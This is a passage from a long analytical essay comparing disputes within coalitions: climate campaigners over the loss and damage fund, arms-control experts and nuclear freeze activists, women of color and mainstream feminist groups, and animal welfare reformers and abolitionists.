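The campaigners came closer to agreement than the governments did. At the July board meeting, a speaker from Demand Climate Justice, a network in the climate justice camp, delivered the statement on behalf of all environmental organisations. She asked for public grants and rapid payment of the pledges. CAN had already opposed the choice of the World Bank as the fund's host, according to e-mc2.gr's *Wealthy nations accused of delaying loss and damage fund with slow payments* (2025), and ActionAid USA calls that choice "deeply problematic". The two camps therefore agreed on who should pay, in what form, and who should not manage the money. These are shared demands by the definitions used for the other movements. The agreement has also lasted more than a decade, which is long for a merely tactical alliance.

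Climate justice groups and mainstream organisations still describe the payment differently. Tasneem Essop, the head of CAN, called the fund a "solidarity fund" while arguing against using it to attract private investment. Tetet Lauron, who spoke for women's groups at the July meeting, said that northern governments owed a "massive climate debt". Calling the payment a debt implies that these governments cannot choose the amount, as they could if they were giving out of solidarity. Essop was answering a different question, though, and may well accept both descriptions. allAfrica quotes Yamide Dagnet of the NRDC, a large American organisation, as saying that the people who suffer most "have contributed the least" to the crisis, so even the NRDC now uses part of the justice argument.

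The two camps still disagree about carbon markets, but neither had to change its position to work with the other on loss and damage. In November 2024, the Durban Group for Climate Justice's *Twenty Years after its Founding Declaration, the Durban Group Reaffirms its Opposition* repeated the call to stop carbon trading altogether.

The rich governments' response is closer to absorption. They accepted the fund and much of the vocabulary, and gave up some control, since developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the board. But that majority has little money to distribute. Lauron told the board it could not be content with managing "scraps equitably". At Antalya, developing countries asked for faster payments after disasters and a clear call for developed countries to contribute. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the EU objected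 to this as "micro-managing" the board. The final text mentions rapid payment only indirectly and drops an earlier reference to "adequate and predictable" resources.

The collapse of the Antalya Pact over fossil fuels divided campaigners again, though not exactly into the same groups as before. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reported that CAN urged governments to reject the draft because it failed to deliver climate justice. According to the Mail & Guardian, Jasper Inventor of Greenpeace said, "We stopped a bad deal that favours fossil fuels," but called the lack of any deal a failure for the worst-hit communities. The Third World Network, which had endorsed the Bali Principles alongside Greenpeace in 2002, published the article in which Chatterjee and Kung blamed the EU.

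The organisers of the People's Climate Summit, held alongside the official talks, took a position closer to Greenpeace's. They also objected to the drafters keeping support for carbon capture, which they consider a false solution. Campaigners who all wanted more money for poor countries could still disagree about whether to give up a sentence on fossil fuels to get a deal.

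## Arms-control experts and anti-nuclear activists

People who fear nuclear war disagree about whether to manage nuclear weapons or abolish them. Supporters of arms control want limits that make governments less likely to use the weapons. They assume that rival states will keep some, and that each will deter the other from attacking because it could still strike back. Supporters of disarmament want to abolish the weapons because they think that deterrence will eventually fail, or that no government should threaten to kill millions of people.

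The two groups often support the same treaty, but their aims can conflict. Many arms-control experts welcome missile submarines, because a government whose submarines no enemy can find has little reason to fire first in a crisis. Supporters of disarmament object that a single submarine can destroy dozens of cities. People who are equally afraid of nuclear war can therefore disagree about whether to pass a military budget.

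At first many of the experts were also activists. After 1945 some scientists who had helped design the atomic bomb formed groups such as the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied politicians and tried to alert the public, as the sociologist Meyer recounts. A mass movement against the bomb followed in the 1950s. Its main organisation, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), had 130 chapters and 25,000 members by 1958, according to Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*. After the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to test only underground, the movement largely disbanded, but the specialists kept working. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on limits for missiles and bombers in the SALT accords of 1972 and 1979, though the US Senate never ratified the second.

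### Forsberg and the freeze

Randall Forsberg, who started the next mass campaign, worked in both arms control and the peace movement. She had been an editor at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and was studying for a doctorate in military policy and arms control at MIT, according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. She had also given talks to peace groups since 1975. In December 1979 she addressed Mobilization for Survival, a coalition whose main backers wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. She recalled telling them that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, most Americans would "completely agree with you". Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, adds that she had first wanted to pair this proposed freeze with a demand for an end to military intervention, but dropped the idea. She told Time that the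 goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

She published her proposal, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", with three peace groups in April 1980. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter from a 1985 guide to arms control, sets out what the two countries would have had to stop:

1. producing uranium and plutonium for weapons
2. testing nuclear weapons
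3. making and assembling warheads
4. testing, producing and deploying missiles meant to carry warheads, and adding aircraft built mainly to deliver them

Each country could repair its existing weapons, and could replace old submarines one for one if the new ones carried only existing missiles. Negotiators would then work on reductions.

Officials had proposed similar freezes before. In 1964 the US government proposed a partial freeze on missiles, bombers and defences. The Soviet Union refused because it was behind and the freeze would have kept it there. In 1970 the Senate voted 73 to 6 for a joint halt to the deployment of strategic weapons. Gerard Smith, who directed the US arms control agency, had considered a plan called "Stop Where We Are". Forsberg's main innovation was to turn a proposal for negotiators into one that town meetings could vote on.

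Voters in three Massachusetts senate districts approved the nuclear freeze in November 1980. By the spring of 1982, 250 town meetings had endorsed it, and a national poll that April found 74 percent in favour. On 12 June about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, in the largest disarmament rally in American history, according to The Progressive's *Where is the Protest* (2024). That November the freeze won on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where it appeared.

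### Weapons that might make war less likely

Some experts thought that a freeze would leave the world in more danger. Their reasoning begins with an assumption of nuclear planners, that it takes about two warheads to destroy one missile in its underground silo. An attacking missile that carries m warheads can therefore destroy

m / 2

enemy missiles. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles for each one it destroys and has fewer left than before. But a missile with ten warheads can destroy five enemy missiles, which may carry 50 warheads between them. In a crisis, each government would be tempted to fire first to avoid losing its missiles on the ground.

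Many arms-control experts therefore wanted to replace multi-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones, such as the planned American Midgetman. The freeze would have banned the Midgetman and kept the existing missiles. It would also have let both countries improve their air defences and submarine-hunting methods, while preventing them from building new bombers and submarine missiles to overcome those improvements.

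But the freeze would also have banned the MX, a new American missile with ten warheads. Forsberg's supporters thought that the MX and two other planned missiles, the Trident II and the Pershing II, were the real danger, because they could destroy Soviet missiles in a first strike. By 1983 the US government planned to build all of them. An expert who opposed the freeze to keep the Midgetman therefore had to accept the MX as well, or trust Congress to fund only the Midgetman.

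President Ronald Reagan objected instead that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) answered that either country could destroy the other in retaliation, and that the United States had about 9,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 7,000. In 1964 the Soviet Union had used the same argument as Reagan, but by October 1983 it had proposed a comprehensive freeze of its own at the United Nations.

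### The dispute over verification

The SALT negotiators had mostly limited things that the United States could count by satellite, such as silos and submarines. Forsberg also wanted to ban production, which took place inside factories, where satellites could not observe it.

The Federation of American Scientists argued that a complete ban would in some ways be easier to check, because a cheat would have to hide the production, the testing and the deployment of a weapon. Suppose that inspectors have an even chance of noticing a violation at each stage, and that missing it once does not make them likelier to miss it again. The chance that the cheat gets through all three stages is then

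1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg likewise argued that the freeze had to be complete so that satellites and on-site inspectors could verify it.

The argument works best for a new type of long-range missile, which needs test flights. It works less well for copies of warheads already tested, or for cruise missiles, which are small and can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The Reagan administration thought that even very intrusive inspections would not reliably detect secret warhead production. Some specialists who had defended the SALT accords against similar doubts agreed that small weapons would be hard to verify. They feared that negotiators would spend years on inspection rules while SALT II stayed unratified.

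Freeze supporters replied that a few hidden bombs would hardly matter when each country had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. That would be true as long as both arsenals stayed that large, but the campaign wanted deep reductions after the freeze, and a hidden stock would matter more as the arsenals shrank. The critics therefore had a stronger case against the campaign's long-term aim than against the freeze itself.

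### Experts who joined the campaign

These arguments divided the experts themselves. Some supporters of the SALT process endorsed the freeze and others opposed it. A third group doubted it would work but backed it to put pressure on Reagan. The Federation of American Scientists listed 20 endorsers with experience of arms control, including Paul Warnke, a US negotiator on SALT II, and William Colby, a former head of the CIA. Forsberg was the only woman on the list. It is hard to explain by status alone why people with similar careers and access to government took opposite positions.

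The experts who joined often meant something more modest by a freeze than the marchers did. The Federation of American Scientists expected a "negotiator's pause" of about five years, limited to what inspectors could verify. It argued that improvements in Soviet air defence would matter little over so short a time. It described the freeze as "a whole class of complicated proposals", although Forsberg had designed it to be simple. The two groups could support the same campaign because nobody had written an authoritative version of the freeze.

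Tension remained over who should make the decisions. Hiroshima survivors, bishops, peace groups and former officials all spoke at a forum that Senator Edward Kennedy held in March 1982. When he asked whether to leave the matter to experts, one witness replied, "The experts have gotten us where we are." George Ball, a former under-secretary of state, also complained about the "logic-chopping" of theoreticians.

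### The freeze in Congress

Kennedy and the Republican senator Mark Hatfield had introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. It called on the two superpowers to "decide when and how" to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze, and then to reduce their arsenals. By April, 17 other senators and more than 100 members of the House supported the resolution or its House counterpart. The freeze was a shared demand by the definitions used for the other movements.

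Opponents soon offered a freeze of their own. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union first cut their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. Since the senators also declared the existing balance unequal, the Soviet Union would have had to cut more. The Federation of American Scientists called this an attempt to "co-opt the word", and it is a clear case of absorption. In August 1982 the House rejected the original proposal by 204 to 202 and passed a version that put reductions first.

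In May 1983 the House passed a resolution that put the freeze first, by 278 votes to 149. Opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution had no legal force, and some members who voted for it also voted for the MX missile. The Senate set its own version aside in October by 58 votes to 40.

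That December the campaigners asked Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests and new missiles if the Soviet Union stopped too. The earlier resolution had brought experts, activists and cautious politicians together partly because it was vague. The new proposal lost some of that support because nobody could vote for it and for the MX missile as well.

### Disputes among the activists

Many activists thought the freeze asked for too little. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that David Edwards, who taught government at the University of Texas in Austin, worried that after winning it people would think "we took care of that" and turn to something else. Older pacifist groups saw the arms race as a symptom of a deeper problem and did not want to campaign on weapons alone. Some radicals broke into secure sites, beat weapons with hammers and poured their own blood on them. The moderates feared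 such acts would frighten off the politicians they were lobbying. The two wings fought for control, and Kretschmer writes that progress stalled.

Robert Benford studied these quarrels in Austin as a participant observer and through interviews and documents. In his 1993 article in Social Forces, he distinguished three types of frame dispute. In a diagnostic dispute, activists disagree about what is wrong and who is to blame. One group may see the problem as new missiles and another as militarism. A prognostic dispute is about what to do, such as whether to lobby for a treaty or block the gates of a weapons plant. In a resonance dispute, activists who may agree on both points argue about how to present their case to everyone else. Forsberg was dealing with resonance when she dropped her demand about intervention to win over more Americans.

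Summarizing Benford's study, Kretschmer writes that the groups at the radical and moderate extremes suffered the worst factionalism and eventually fell apart when they could not settle the issues. Benford himself found that disputes could help a movement as well as harm it. A quarrel can exhaust a small group, or it can leave two groups with separate tasks and happier members. But he studied one city, where many activists knew one another. His three types of dispute are easier to apply elsewhere than his findings about harm, because national experts and local activists had fewer personal ties to lose.

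Kretschmer adds that people tend to blame factions for a decline that has other causes. In a growing movement, the losers of an argument can start a new group and few outsiders notice, but when a movement is losing money and members, the same argument looks like the cause of the decline.

### Cohn's year among the strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how experts treated people who did not speak their language. In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of ten women among 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. She then stayed for a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, interviewing students and talking with analysts. She liked many of the men she met but was disturbed by phrases such as "collateral damage", meaning dead civilians, and "clean bombs", which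 release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation.

When Cohn asked her questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant, simple-minded or both, however well informed the questions were. They gave her long, detailed answers once she began to use terms such as "escalation dominance", but she could no longer say what she wanted to say. The nearest thing to "peace" in this language was "strategic stability", which refers to the balance between weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a "soft-headed activist".

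One of Cohn's examples uses the same arithmetic that experts used against the freeze. A columnist had written that in a world of single-warhead missiles an attacker would end up "worse off" than its victim, meaning only that the attacker would have fewer missiles left. Cohn pointed out that the victim would have just suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions. An arms-control expert could answer that the calculation is about what might tempt a government to attack, and that preventing the attack is the best thing anyone can do for the victims. But Cohn also noticed that the calculation had changed how she thought, and that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn.

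Her account covers one unnamed centre, as seen by one critic of nuclear policy. She did not count the men's responses or compare them with how they treated a man who asked the same questions in plain English, so she cannot show how common this treatment was or how much of it was due to her sex. The men at the centre treated her differently after she changed her vocabulary, which suggests that language was a barrier in itself. This was not a planned experiment, though, and by then she also knew more about the subject and the men knew her better.

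Later evidence supports this. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) cites interviews in which people described deterrence policy as a closed, male-dominated field that favored abstract logic. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) explores how Cohn's ideas influenced Larkin's career in the field.

Cohn saw no easy solution for activists. Nobody with power would listen to them unless they learned the language, but learning it might lead them to stop asking whether the weapons should exist. She also suspected that officials used strategic theory mainly to justify decisions they had made for other reasons. If she was right, learning the language would get activists a hearing but might not give them any influence over those decisions.

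### The merger of 1987 and the argument about Reagan

In 1987 the Freeze campaign merged with SANE to form SANE/Freeze, which later became Peace Action. The Freeze brought a network of local groups, and SANE brought a national membership and experience of lobbying in Washington. The two had begun more than 20 years apart, so their merger shows that organisations with separate origins can unite completely. But both were campaigning groups that had already worked for the same proposal, and the merger did little to repair relations with the specialists who had opposed that proposal.

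Historians disagree about whether the movement changed Reagan's policy. Wittner, a historian and peace activist, thinks the Freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, with help from disarmament groups in other countries. Some of the dates support him. While the freeze debate was intensifying, Miller's article *Nuclear Arms Control* predicted that public pressure could push the administration into talks on long-range weapons sooner than it wanted. On 31 May 1982 Reagan announced that such talks would open in June.

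The Progressive reports the more specific claim that the Central Park rally helped persuade Reagan to meet Soviet leaders. But he had announced the arms talks 12 days before the rally, and he did not hold a summit with a Soviet leader until he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. The rally may have added to general pressure, but it was probably not decisive.

Other historians give the movement less credit. Paul Lettow argued in a 2005 book that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign existed. Defenders of Reagan's arms build-up point to the 1987 treaty in which he and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The freeze would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe, so in their view Reagan would have had nothing to trade for the Soviet ones. Reed suggests that the movement also had influence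 in Moscow, where Gorbachev's advisers, including scientists, took up ideas from Western campaigners and experts.

Much of what Forsberg had asked for happened. By the end of 1992 both countries had stopped testing, and the United States had stopped building new warheads. But by then the Soviet Union had collapsed. There is fairly good evidence that the movement hastened the opening of talks. It is much harder to show that it caused the later agreements, because Gorbachev's rise to power and the Soviet economic crisis would also explain them.

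### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

With only one superpower left, demanding that both sides freeze their nuclear arsenals made less sense. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* compared surveys of American peace groups from 1988 and 1992 and found that they had moved away from proposals like the freeze. The next large campaign, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), began work in 2007, outside the nuclear-armed states' negotiations. It was a coalition that grew out of a doctors' movement. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors.

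The campaigners had changed the subject from the survival of missiles to the survival of people, as Cohn wanted. They also relied on experts, mainly doctors, scientists and humanitarian lawyers, so the dispute was partly about which expertise should count.

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use them. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty came into force in January 2021, but Reed noted in early 2024 that no nuclear-armed state or NATO member had signed.

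The critics' simplest objection is that a ban binding only states without nuclear weapons does not remove any warheads. Reed puts the world's total at about 63,000 warheads in 1985 and 12,500 in recent years, a fall of four-fifths. Most of that fall happened before the ban, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and decisions each made alone. Critics also argue that campaigners can pressure democratic governments but hardly those of Russia, China or North Korea. The Reagan administration had made a similar point about the nuclear freeze, expecting that the United States, as an open society, would obey it and the Soviet Union would evade it.

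Supporters of the ban reply that it is meant to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that governments, banks and voters gradually turn against them. They cite the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which also began without the largest military powers. The comparison has limits, because no great power relied on landmines for its survival. Even the norm against landmines has proved fragile. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

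The two sides also disagree about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons and all parties promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Critics of the ban fear that a rival treaty will weaken the old one. Supporters say they are carrying out the promise that the nuclear-armed states have neglected. The parties to the 1968 treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022, mainly for reasons other than the ban. In 2015 they disagreed about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to passages about a nuclear power station it had occupied in Ukraine.

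This divide follows nationality more closely than the one over the freeze did. Governments that possess nuclear weapons, or rely on an ally's, mostly reject the ban, while many governments without that protection support it. But these governments' positions also follow from their interests. A Polish minister who expects American weapons to deter Russia has a reason to oppose the ban that an Austrian minister lacks, even if they went to the same university and agree about what a nuclear explosion does to a city.

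Verification is again a problem. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms and then destroy its weapons under international supervision, but the drafters left the choice of supervisor until later. Critics see this as proof that the campaigners did not take the technical work seriously. Supporters reply that the details depend on which country disarms first. Whichever country does, the inspectors will have to confirm that it has dismantled real warheads without learning how to build one, and they will need arms-control specialists to devise a way to do this.

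## Women of color and mainstream feminism

Women of color have argued for decades with large American feminist organisations, including the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Planned Parenthood, about whose problems feminism should address. Like the environmental justice organisers of 1990, these critics spoke openly about race, but they also developed a theory of how a movement can overlook some of the people it claims to represent.

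### The Combahee River Collective

The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black women who began meeting in Boston in 1974, wrote one of the theory's founding texts, *A Black Feminist Statement* (1977). Many of them had been active in the civil rights movement, Black nationalism or the Black Panthers. They wanted a politics that was anti-racist, unlike that of white women, and anti-sexist, unlike that of Black and white men.

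They called their approach "identity politics" and believed that the most radical politics came "directly out of our own identity". No other movement had made the oppression of Black women a priority, so they concluded that only Black women cared enough to work against it consistently. This implies that a person's social position affects which problems she notices and keeps working on, which is a more specific claim than that people favour their own group.

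Most of the group's politics concerned several forms of oppression at once, and its members needed Black men as allies against racism. They rejected lesbian separatism because it left out Black men and children, and they worked with socialist feminists on abortion rights. But they thought ending racism in the white women's movement was white women's job.

Sharing a race and a sex did not keep the members of the Combahee River Collective united. They had left the National Black Feminist Organization, which they considered bourgeois and unfocused. They then quarreled among themselves. At first they saw the quarrel as one between lesbians and straight women, but they later attributed it to class and political differences as well.

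### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw made the argument more exact in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which criticised courts, feminists and anti-racist activists for examining race and sex separately. They tended to treat white women as the victims of sex discrimination and Black men as the victims of race discrimination. She used the word "intersectionality" for the way race and sex combine, and one of her main examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors.

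The company's plant in St Louis had employed only one Black woman before 1970, a janitor, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). It hired 6 in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. That made 155 in a workforce of about 8,500, or less than 2 percent, while Black women were nearly 22 percent of the area's population. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off its newest workers first. The workforce shrank from 8,561 to 6,378, a loss of

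(8,561 − 6,378) / 8,561 ≈ 25 percent.

Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job. The five women sued under a 1964 law that bans workplace discrimination based on race or sex, arguing that the layoff rule prolonged the effects of the company's earlier refusal to hire them.

The trial judge was willing to consider race or sex, "but not a combination of both", which he thought would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976) deals with the two claims in turn:

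1. On sex, the judge ruled for General Motors, partly because it had hired women before 1964. But those women were white. Some women worked in the "cushion room", where the plant made car seats, but no Black women worked there.
2. On race, he accepted that the women had stated a claim, but he dismissed it and suggested that they join another suit about racial discrimination by the company. The judge in that case refused to combine the two, and Crenshaw notes that he never considered the seniority system.

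This method can miss the problem. Suppose a factory employs 60 white men, 20 Black men, 20 white women and no Black women. A court that asks whether it employs women finds 20, and a court that asks whether it employs Black people also finds 20. Neither court learns that the factory employs no Black women.

The judge also feared that protected groups would multiply by "permutation and combination". The law names five grounds (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin), which can be taken singly or together in 31 ways. Crenshaw replied that white men who complain of reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, since the policies they object to may not harm white women or Black men. She had found no court that rejected a white man's claim for combining the two. A combined claim also requires no new right, because the law already forbids discrimination on each ground.

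Other judges made nearly the opposite mistake. In a case against Hughes Helicopters, a court doubted that a woman who had complained of discrimination as a Black woman could represent white women. She then had to rely on statistics about Black women alone, who were so few that promoting two of them would have brought the company up to the expected number. Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where someone can be hit by a car from any direction or by several at once. She thought courts were refusing to help Black women until they showed whether race or sex had caused the harm.

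The appeals court in the General Motors case did not fully accept the trial judge's reasoning. It reversed part of his decision and upheld the rest on other grounds, after the Supreme Court had ruled that seniority systems could be lawful even if they prolonged discrimination from before the 1964 law. The women might therefore have lost the argument over layoffs even if the trial judge had accepted their combined claim. Crenshaw also acknowledged that some courts did protect Black women specifically as Black women. The case illustrates a faulty way of reasoning, but it does not prove that the five women lost their lawsuit because of that reasoning alone.

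### Separate roads to feminism

Many scholars had asked why so few women of color joined feminist organisations in the 1960s and 1970s. Roth (2004), in *Separate Roads to Feminism*, thought these scholars had overlooked the organisations that women of color formed themselves. Black and white feminist groups had formed by 1968, and Chicana (Mexican American) feminists were organising by 1969. Black feminists came out of the civil rights and Black liberation movements, Chicana feminists came out of the Chicano movement, and the white feminists she studied came out of the white left.

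Roth attributed the split between white feminists and feminists of color to their circumstances, not to a natural division of women by race. Women of color had less money and education than white women, even when they counted as middle class in their own communities. They were also loyal to movements in which men accused feminists of dividing the cause. And many activists had come to believe that the only authentic politics was "organizing one's own". Roth agreed that white feminists' racism was real, but she objected to treating it as the only cause, because that made women of color seem to be merely reacting to white women.

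If Roth is right, these feminists had never been united, so improvement in their relations should be judged by whether separate groups could work together and share decisions, not by whether they merged. A Black feminist who preferred a Black organisation was not necessarily in conflict with NOW, and NOW could have recruited her without improving relations between the organisations.

But the separation was not complete. The Combahee River Collective wrote that Black and working women had been in the feminist movement "from its start", and that racism and elitism had obscured their part in it. Roth acknowledges that Black women were instrumental in founding NOW and that some feminists worked across racial lines. These facts fit her thesis if individuals mixed more than organisations did, but they make it less convincing for NOW than for the groups on the left.

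The sociologists Myra Marx Ferree and Beth Hess raised a different objection. They accepted that feminism was not unified, but thought activists needed the "fiction of unity" as a political tool. Roth answered that feminists of color had found this fiction harmful because it kept them from participating fully.

### Reproductive justice and the march of 2004

An organisation can take up the concerns of women of color without giving any of them power, or appoint them without changing its agenda. The campaign for abortion rights shows that it can matter which change comes first.

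In July 1994 activists at a pro-choice conference in Chicago heard about the Clinton administration's health care plan, which left out abortion and other care that Black women needed. Twelve Black women met in a hotel room to decide on a response. Loretta Ross, one of the twelve, recalls in Mother Jones' *Reproductive Justice Was a Revolution. Here’s Why It Matters in Trump 2.0* (2025) that they combined "reproductive rights" and "social justice" into "reproductive justice". The term covers the rights not to have a child, to have one, and to raise children in safe conditions. The right to have children mattered because doctors and officials had sterilised many women of color against their will.

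More than 800 women signed newspaper advertisements that demanded full reproductive care, including abortion. The organisers left out their new term because they thought nobody would understand it. People in one later focus group thought it had something to do with photocopiers, so the organisers were probably right.

Some prominent abortion rights groups opposed the idea because they feared a wider frame would make abortion seem less important. Ross and her co-author, the philosopher Marlene Fried, thought the narrow frame had already failed poor women. Congress had banned federal funding for abortion in 1976, so legal abortion did little for women who could not afford it. Fried, who is white and had helped women pay for abortions, said reproductive justice gave her a language for views she already held. Her support suggests that experience of a problem can matter as much as race.

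The new agenda of 1994 came from outside the mainstream groups and did not depend on a change in their membership. In 1997 Ross helped found SisterSong, a collective of women of color that promoted the agenda. The mainstream groups had to negotiate over it in 2003, when they wanted SisterSong to join a "March for Freedom of Choice" planned for the following year.

SisterSong rejected the march's name and asked for "March for Women's Human Rights" instead. NOW and the Feminist Majority Foundation agreed, but NARAL Pro-Choice America and Planned Parenthood did not. The groups settled on the name of an earlier march, the March for Women's Lives, according to Ross's essay *Women’s Rights Are Human Rights and the Women’s March on Washington* (Rewire News Group, 2017). The four mainstream groups were all established national organisations, but they split two against two. This looks more like a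 frame dispute than a division by race, although SisterSong started it.

Ross became a co-director of the march, so women of color gained a share in running it as well as a new name. This was joint work by the definitions used earlier, at least for one event. The demands widened to include opposition to the Iraq war and the death penalty, and debt relief for poor countries. The mainstream groups gained a larger coalition. Ross puts attendance at 1.15 million, but we can't tell from that figure how many people came because of the wider agenda. Her essay is one negotiator's account, and NARAL and Planned Parenthood might explain their objections differently.

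In this case the agenda changed first, because SisterSong would take part only if the event was renamed. But much of the press still called it an abortion rights march. Ross complained that the message had been "too complicated for the mainstream media". The coverage also counts against the fear that a wider frame would obscure abortion.

### The Women's March and after

The Women's March of January 2017 followed the opposite order. Teresa Shook, a white retired lawyer, started it with a Facebook event after Donald Trump's election. Critics soon objected that the first organisers were nearly all white, and Tamika Mallory, Carmen Perez and Linda Sarsour joined Bob Bland as national co-chairs. The organisers then published a platform that covered police violence, immigration and workers' rights as well as abortion. Their theme was "Women's Rights Are Human Rights", close to the wording that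 two of the large groups had refused in 2003.

Under the new leadership, some women of color still asked whether they should support a march that a white woman had started. Ross thought they should take their places without waiting for an invitation, and asked whether they were to support only ideas they had thought of first. She was less welcoming to opponents of abortion who wanted to march as feminists, because she thought membership in the movement depended on belief rather than sex. In Rewire News Group, she wrote that having the "right" genitalia did not make someone a feminist.

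Broadening the leadership also did not prevent later conflict. In 2018 Shook called on the four co-chairs to resign and accused them of allowing antisemitism into the movement, which they denied. Three of them left the board the next year.

Women of color kept a visible role in later marches. Monica Simpson, SisterSong's executive director, spoke at a national demonstration described in The Nation's *At the March for Abortion Rights*. More than four years after the first Women's March, its organisers were campaigning for "abortion justice", according to NewsOne's *Women's March Building Broad Coalition In Fight For Abortion Justice*. The phrase takes the word "justice" from reproductive justice but names only one of that framework's concerns. *Coalitional Accountability for Feminist Rhetoricians in a Post-Roe World* similarly cautions academics against adopting the framework without its history.

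By December 2025 Mother Jones was describing reproductive justice as a critical part of the wider reproductive rights movement. Fried warned that under Trump activists might again be tempted to protect a few rights by giving up the others, which suggests that the wider agenda is not yet secure. The interview contains no budgets or staff figures, so it is better evidence that the idea has spread than that the large organisations share their money. There is even less evidence about relations in 2026.

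### The charge of fragmentation

People have long accused women who raise race and sex together of dividing a movement. In 1851 Sojourner Truth, who had escaped slavery, rose to speak at a women's rights conference in Ohio. Crenshaw recounts that many white women wanted to silence her because they feared she would draw attention from votes for women to abolition, though historians dispute parts of the traditional account of the speech. A century later, Black activists raised the same objection to the Boston collective, accusing Black feminists of dividing the struggle against racism.

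Crenshaw replied that narrow categories cause the division. She asks readers to imagine a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with those with the most disadvantages at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch, but only those at the top of the pile can reach it, so each person has a reason to guard her place. A campaign that began with those at the bottom would have to change the whole arrangement, so everyone in the basement could gain by joining it. The political scientist Dara Strolovitch later surveyed advocacy organisations on how much they work for their least advantaged members.

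The reply is persuasive when the same rule harms everyone in the coalition, but a measure that protects one woman sometimes burdens another. A waiting period before sterilisation gives a woman time to resist a doctor who is pressing her to agree, but it also delays a woman who has already decided to have the operation. Feminists disagreed about such rules in the 1970s, and even with a broader agenda they would still have had to choose whether to support them.

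## Animal welfare reformers and animal rights abolitionists

Animal welfare reformers want farmers to treat animals better, with larger pens, barns without cages and less painful slaughter. Abolitionists, who borrowed their name from the campaign against slavery, want people to stop using animals altogether, and think such reforms only prolong the wrong. Both sides are made up of much the same kinds of people, so their quarrel makes a useful contrast with the quarrels over race in feminism and environmentalism.

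Many abolitionists began as welfare reformers, so the divide is closer to a split within one movement than to a dispute between two unrelated groups. Gary Francione, an American law professor and the abolitionists' leading theorist, says in The Abolitionist Approach's *The Abolitionist Theory of Gary* that most abolitionists, like him, were once involved in the "corporate movement", his term for the large animal charities.

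### Suffering and property

The reformers' best-known philosopher is Peter Singer, who published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. He pointed out that some people with severe mental disabilities cannot speak or reason any better than many animals, yet most of us would be appalled if anyone farmed these people or experimented on them. The only remaining reason to treat animals differently is their species, which Singer thinks is no better a reason than race or sex. According to *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism*, his position was already far more favorable to animals than the older idea of animal welfare, which gave their interests little weight.

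Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges an action by how much suffering and satisfaction it causes. He has argued that many animals have no idea of the future they lose when they die, so a painless death may not harm them the way it would harm a person. He could imagine a world in which people mostly eat plants and occasionally treat themselves to free-range eggs. On this view, the main wrong in farming is the suffering it causes, so a law that reduces that suffering is progress even if every farm stays open.

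Francione also rejects species as an excuse, but he concludes that animals have a right not to be property. Treating them better doesn't satisfy that right, just as a slave owner who stops using the whip still owns slaves. He also argues that in practice welfare standards "rarely go beyond" the protection that efficient use of the animals already requires. Careful stunning before slaughter, for instance, also prevents injuries to workers and damage to the meat. And he claims that praise from advocates makes customers comfortable, which outweighs any benefit to the animals. His example is the public praise that PETA, one of the largest animal rights groups, gave McDonald's after the company adopted slaughter guidelines by the meat-industry consultant Temple Grandin.

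In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), Francione called people who hope to reach abolition through better treatment "new welfarists." In a review of the book, the lawyer Steven Wise compared the dispute to the rancor between Americans who wanted slavery to fade away and those who wanted to end it at once. The comparison can mislead because Francione does not expect animal use to end overnight. He accepts gradual change as long as each step weakens animals' status as property, and he regards veganism as the movement's basic principle.

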